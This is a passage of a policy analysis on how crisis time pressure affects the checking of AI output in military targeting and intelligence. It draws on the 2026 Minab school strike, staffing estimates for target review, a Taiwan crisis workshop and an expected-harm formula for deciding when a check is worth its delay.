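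Studies of doctors have found similar results. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan chatbot advice and, for one group, planted errors in the advice on half the cases. That group scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

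None of the participants were intelligence officers, but the results suggest that a deadline makes a good tool more useful and leaves less time to notice a bad answer, without necessarily making people more gullible. An agency that wants answers checked therefore has to provide the time and people to do it, because reminding staff to be careful probably won't be enough.

### Checking 342 targets a day

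The 2026 air campaign against Iran gives a sense of how many people it might take to check targets. Planners used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. By Shanahan's account, it draws on about 170 sources of intelligence, and at the time it included Anthropic's Claude. The US military struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. If a person spent 30 minutes checking each target, the checks would take about 171 staff hours a day. That is about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, which a command running a war could surely provide.

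The real number would be higher than 21, because some proposed targets would fail the check and staff need days off and breaks from studying images. If a quarter of the targets failed, staff would have to examine 456 a day to approve 342. If each person also had six useful hours in a shift and worked five shifts a week, the work would take 53 people.

The busiest day would also require far more staff than the average day. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one. Checking them all would take 500 hours, so about 63 people would be needed to finish that day. A team of 21 would check 336 and leave 664 waiting. If the military struck all 1,000 that day, it struck about 324 a day for the rest of the campaign. The team could then clear only about 12 targets from the backlog each day and would need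 another 55 days to finish, by which time the war's main phase would be over.

Several reviewers can work at once, but only a few people approve targets. Shanahan told the panel that a three-star commander usually decides which proposed targets to hit. Spending two minutes on each of 342 targets would take that commander more than 11 hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment estimated about 70 seconds per decision on a day with 1,000 strikes. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives about 86 seconds, which assumes that one person makes every decision in sequence around the clock.

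The calculation also assumes that the reviewers know what to look for. Shanahan thought Central Command probably did not have enough targeting experts. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, ten people could review 160 targets a day and one person could review 16. The team's members are the sort of people one would want as reviewers, though their job was never to check every target.

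Leaders receive few enough AI-assisted items that a small staff could check them all. If 40 items a day go to the president and the most senior advisers, spending half an hour on each would take 20 hours, which is a day's work for two or three people. Workload is therefore a weak excuse for skipping these checks. It is a much better excuse at lower levels, where software sorts millions of intercepts, too many for any affordable number of people to check.

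### The Minab school strike

On the campaign's first morning, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 killed, mostly children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. A July letter to the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children.

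The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military's first reviews indicated within a week that an American strike had hit the school.

This was a targeting mistake, and the public accounts don't suggest that anyone gave a leader bad advice about whether to go to war. The case is relevant to crisis rules because warnings existed and commanders reportedly bypassed them to save time.

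American databases listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

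Commanders received other warnings. According to Common Dreams, three people told CNN that senior officials had been sent messages about problems with the intelligence behind the target list. Two of Cohen's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

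The United States and Israel had chosen when to attack. Whatever deadline the commanders felt that morning, Iran had not set it.

Many people initially blamed AI for the strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that a closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Later reports support the headline but spread the blame more widely. One analyst had seen the change, but a badly connected tool kept the note from planners, and commanders reportedly ignored warnings.

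AI may still have added to the haste. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. It is not publicly known whether Maven had raised this target's priority.

A compulsory check might have prevented the strike. For example, a rule could have blocked any strike based on imagery more than a year old until a named person had examined a recent picture and searched public maps. That might have delayed some of the first day's strikes, perhaps reducing the element of surprise, but planners could have done most of the checking in the weeks before. A human-only channel would not have prevented the strike, because people made the original mistake. If CNN's sources are right, provenance warnings alone did not prevent it either.

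Fewer people were left to insist on such a check. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the US military improved its targeting in earlier years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on nearby civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's main programme for reducing civilian harm.

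The military has since added more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Using AI to check targets this way is sensible, but Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the official database, and a commander in a hurry could bypass the new warnings too.

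### The case for leaving staff their tools

Opponents of restriction can also cite Minab. People working from old photographs put a school on a target list, and software that compared the list with a public map might have removed it.

Their argument about rivals is harder to answer. A government that gives up AI when a crisis starts cannot know whether the other side has done the same. If Chinese staff can find American ships, compare options and issue orders in one hour while American staff need four, American leaders will keep responding to a situation that has already changed. Staff who are out of practice at working without AI would be slower still. A navy that finds the other fleet second may not get a chance to attack. Hegseth's strategy follows from this fear of being slower than a rival.

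Unread material can also contain a warning. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic, one of which called the next day "zero hour". Linguists did not translate them until 12 September. Neither message mentioned a place or target, so an earlier translation might not have saved anyone. But a crisis rule that returned all translation to people would cause many more such delays, and some of the delayed messages would be more specific.

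Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, extends the case to nuclear crises. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI to estimate how an opponent would react, but would not let it choose targets or courses of action. In his example, a model predicts the response to an American conventional attack on a Chinese naval base. It gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input. Peters argues that it is irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts such reactions better than people can.

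Nuclear powers have fought each other so rarely that nobody can test whether the model's estimate of 10 per cent should have been 2 or 30. A human expert's guess has no better record, though a president may be less likely to mistake it for a measurement. Peters's proposal is more persuasive if staff use the model to find reactions they had overlooked and leave out the percentages.

Evidence on whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people is also thin. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The technology has since improved so much that these figures are a poor guide to current systems. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.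 Feldstein wants the AI systems' performance in the Iran war tested. Shanahan would add a comparison of people alone, machines alone and the two together, which would be much more useful than either side's anecdotes.

The argument for using AI because it is fast is strongest for finding, sorting and translating material, where mistakes can still be corrected. It is weaker for starting an attack or boarding a ship, where an hour's delay matters only if the opponent can use that time to its advantage.

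### A Taiwan crisis with an AI adviser

AI does not always speed up decisions. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024), the Carnegie Endowment convened technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences.

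The experts immediately asked how the AI assistant worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. The assistant gave them another source of advice to assess and more material to weigh and authenticate. They also had to consider whether AI was behind China's moves, and what to do if the public saw a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest.

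Chivvis and Kavanagh thought some of this delay could be valuable. An AI system could help against groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too readily, by raising new options or challenging the group's preferred plan. But it could also create groupthink if everyone assumed it knew best. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a lower-ranking analyst might hesitate to contradict either.

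They also noted that the agency that builds the system may shape its advice, and that the defence department has the most money to build one. A president who gets advice from a Pentagon model but not from a State Department equivalent may see more military options than diplomatic ones.

The workshop was a single discussion about a hypothetical tool, so it can't show how much time AI would add or save. Its participants were also new to the assistant. Staff who have used a chatbot every day for two years may ask far fewer questions, which would save time but remove much of the scrutiny that made the delay worthwhile. A crisis rule could preserve that scrutiny by requiring someone to ask the tool for the best case against the preferred plan.

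### Minutes, hours and days

A rule that suits a blockade would be dangerous during a missile warning, when leaders have much less time to decide. The proposed measures fit together better if which ones apply depends on the time available.

| Time available | Example | Measures that fit | Who does the work | What leaders give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Possible missile attack | Separate readings from two kinds of sensor; a spoken statement of whether AI supplied the key fact; no hold on the alert | Officers already on watch, one of whom has the job of voicing doubts | A written assessment and any second reading of the evidence |
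| Hours | Plan to board a ship | A person checks the one or two claims behind the order; a label blocks the order until then | A linguist, an imagery analyst and a regional specialist, on duty day and night | A full review of the other evidence, and perhaps the chance to act first |
| Days | Blockade or mobilisation | A human-only team reports first; separate evidence; written dissent | Six to ten analysts from other desks | Attention to other countries |

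*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) estimates that an American president might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate once sensors detect a launch. No human team can produce an independent assessment in that time. Higgins wants AI to give leaders more time by detecting and sorting evidence sooner, and warns against using the time saved to make the decision itself faster. If software saves four minutes, for instance, watch officers could spend them comparing radar and satellite data. Higgins would also require warning systems to keep working without AI, which matters if somebody has to switch it off.

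The night team in the middle row costs the most relative to how often anyone would need it. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so three posts need about 15. An agency could reduce the cost by giving the team ordinary work until an order arrives that depends on an unconfirmed AI claim.

When days are available, lack of time is seldom a good reason to skip the human-only team. But staffing it pulls six analysts who know China well away from watching everything else about China. An opponent might exploit that, so some of the team should come from training schools, universities or the recently retired, provided they already have security clearances.

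Somebody also has to decide which row applies, and officers who want to act may claim to have less time than they do. It helps to ask who set the deadline, because staff must work within a deadline imposed by an opponent's missiles, but the leader can move one that comes from the government's own plan, as at Minab.

### When a check is worth the wait

A check is worth its delay when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm of waiting. In symbols, staff should wait if

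p × c × H > (1 − p) × q × L

where p is the chance that the report is wrong, c is the chance that the check would reveal this, and H is the harm of acting on a false report. On the other side, q is the chance that waiting loses the opportunity to act on a true report, and L is the harm if that happens.

Suppose crisis staff receive 100 reports of ships carrying nuclear components, and checking each report takes an hour. All the numbers here are assumed. Ten of the reports are false, and the checks would catch seven of those. Boarding a ship by mistake does 100 units of harm, so the checks prevent 700 units. For the 90 true reports, the hour's delay lets the ship escape in 5 per cent of cases, or 4.5 times on average. Each escape does 20 units of harm, so the delays cause 90 units in total. The checks therefore prevent far more harm than they cause.

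The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. With everything else unchanged, the check would still be worthwhile if only 2 per cent of reports were false, or if a mistaken boarding did only 13 units of harm, which is less than the harm from letting a real cargo through.

But suppose a second hour of checking would catch one more false report, preventing 100 units of harm, and let nine more ships escape, causing 180 units. The commander should then act after the first hour and accept that some false reports will get through, as two of the original ten would even after a second hour.

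Nobody can measure the harm of a clash between two navies, so the formula will not settle a real dispute, but people can use it to find out what they disagree about. Two officers may both think the report is almost certainly true, while one fears the consequences of a mistake much more than the other.

Staff should work out the holds for each kind of action in peacetime, because a commander who already believes a report will set p close to zero, and the formula will then give no reason to check anything. The commander should be able to shorten a hold only by giving a reason in writing.

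### Unofficial AI use

Cutting off an approved tool may push people towards an unapproved one. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries found that 78 per cent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Commercial surveys of office staff are a weak guide to intelligence agencies, which usually ban personal phones from secure rooms. But people in government also sometimes choose convenience over security. In March 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, after one of them added a journalist by mistake. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency had put sensitive but unclassified contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT.

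An analyst in a secure room can't easily paste an intercept into a public chatbot, but can walk to the car park and ask it from a phone how China usually responds when someone boards one of its ships. That question may reveal an operation to the company that runs the chatbot, or to anyone who has broken into its systems. A ban that staff evade also makes AI's influence harder to trace than open use would, because the answer could shape an assessment with no record of its source, and readers would believe that no AI had been involved.

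Agencies can reduce the temptation to use unapproved tools by keeping the approved tool available for tasks the crisis rule permits, such as translation and search, and blocking the functions the rule forbids. A person could still get a summary from a search tool by wording the request indirectly, but the agency would have a log of it. Analysts also need to be able to admit using an unapproved tool without ending their careers. Otherwise few will, and the team will lose its chance to recheck the judgement before it reaches the president.

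### Measuring compliance in exercises

No agency has published figures on how often its staff complete required checks of AI output under pressure. An exercise could produce them fairly cheaply. Staff would work through the same kind of crisis twice, once with a normal volume of reports and once with three times as many. Each time, the organisers would plant 60 errors in the AI summaries, including invented claims, false sources and omissions.

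If staff caught 45 of the 60 planted errors at normal volume, the true rate would probably lie between about 63 and 84 per cent. If they caught only 30 at triple volume, the drop would be too large to put down to chance. Organisers should also record how many checks staff completed and how long each took, since someone who checks forty documents in four seconds cannot have read them. They should plant some genuine warnings too and measure how much the rules delayed them, because a team that catches every error by delaying everything has failed the exercise.

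People behave better when they know someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) found that hospital staff used hand-sanitiser dispensers about three times as often when an auditor could see them. Exercise results will therefore overstate how well staff keep to the rules, and an agency should compare them with software logs from ordinary busy weeks. The agency could also survey staff anonymously afterwards about whether they had used unapproved tools, which its own logs would not show.

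Poor results may reflect workload rather than a lack of discipline. If staff complete nine in ten checks on a quiet day and four in ten on a busy one, the agency has to add people or require fewer checks. If it requires fewer, it would do better to choose the most important ones itself than to let tired staff decide which to skip.

The exercise should include the commanders who will give the orders, because senior officers reportedly bypassed the warnings at Minab. Halfway through, with aircraft in the air and a superior on the phone asking for a decision, a label would appear on the report behind the order, marking its central claim as unconfirmed. The organisers would then record whether the commander waited.
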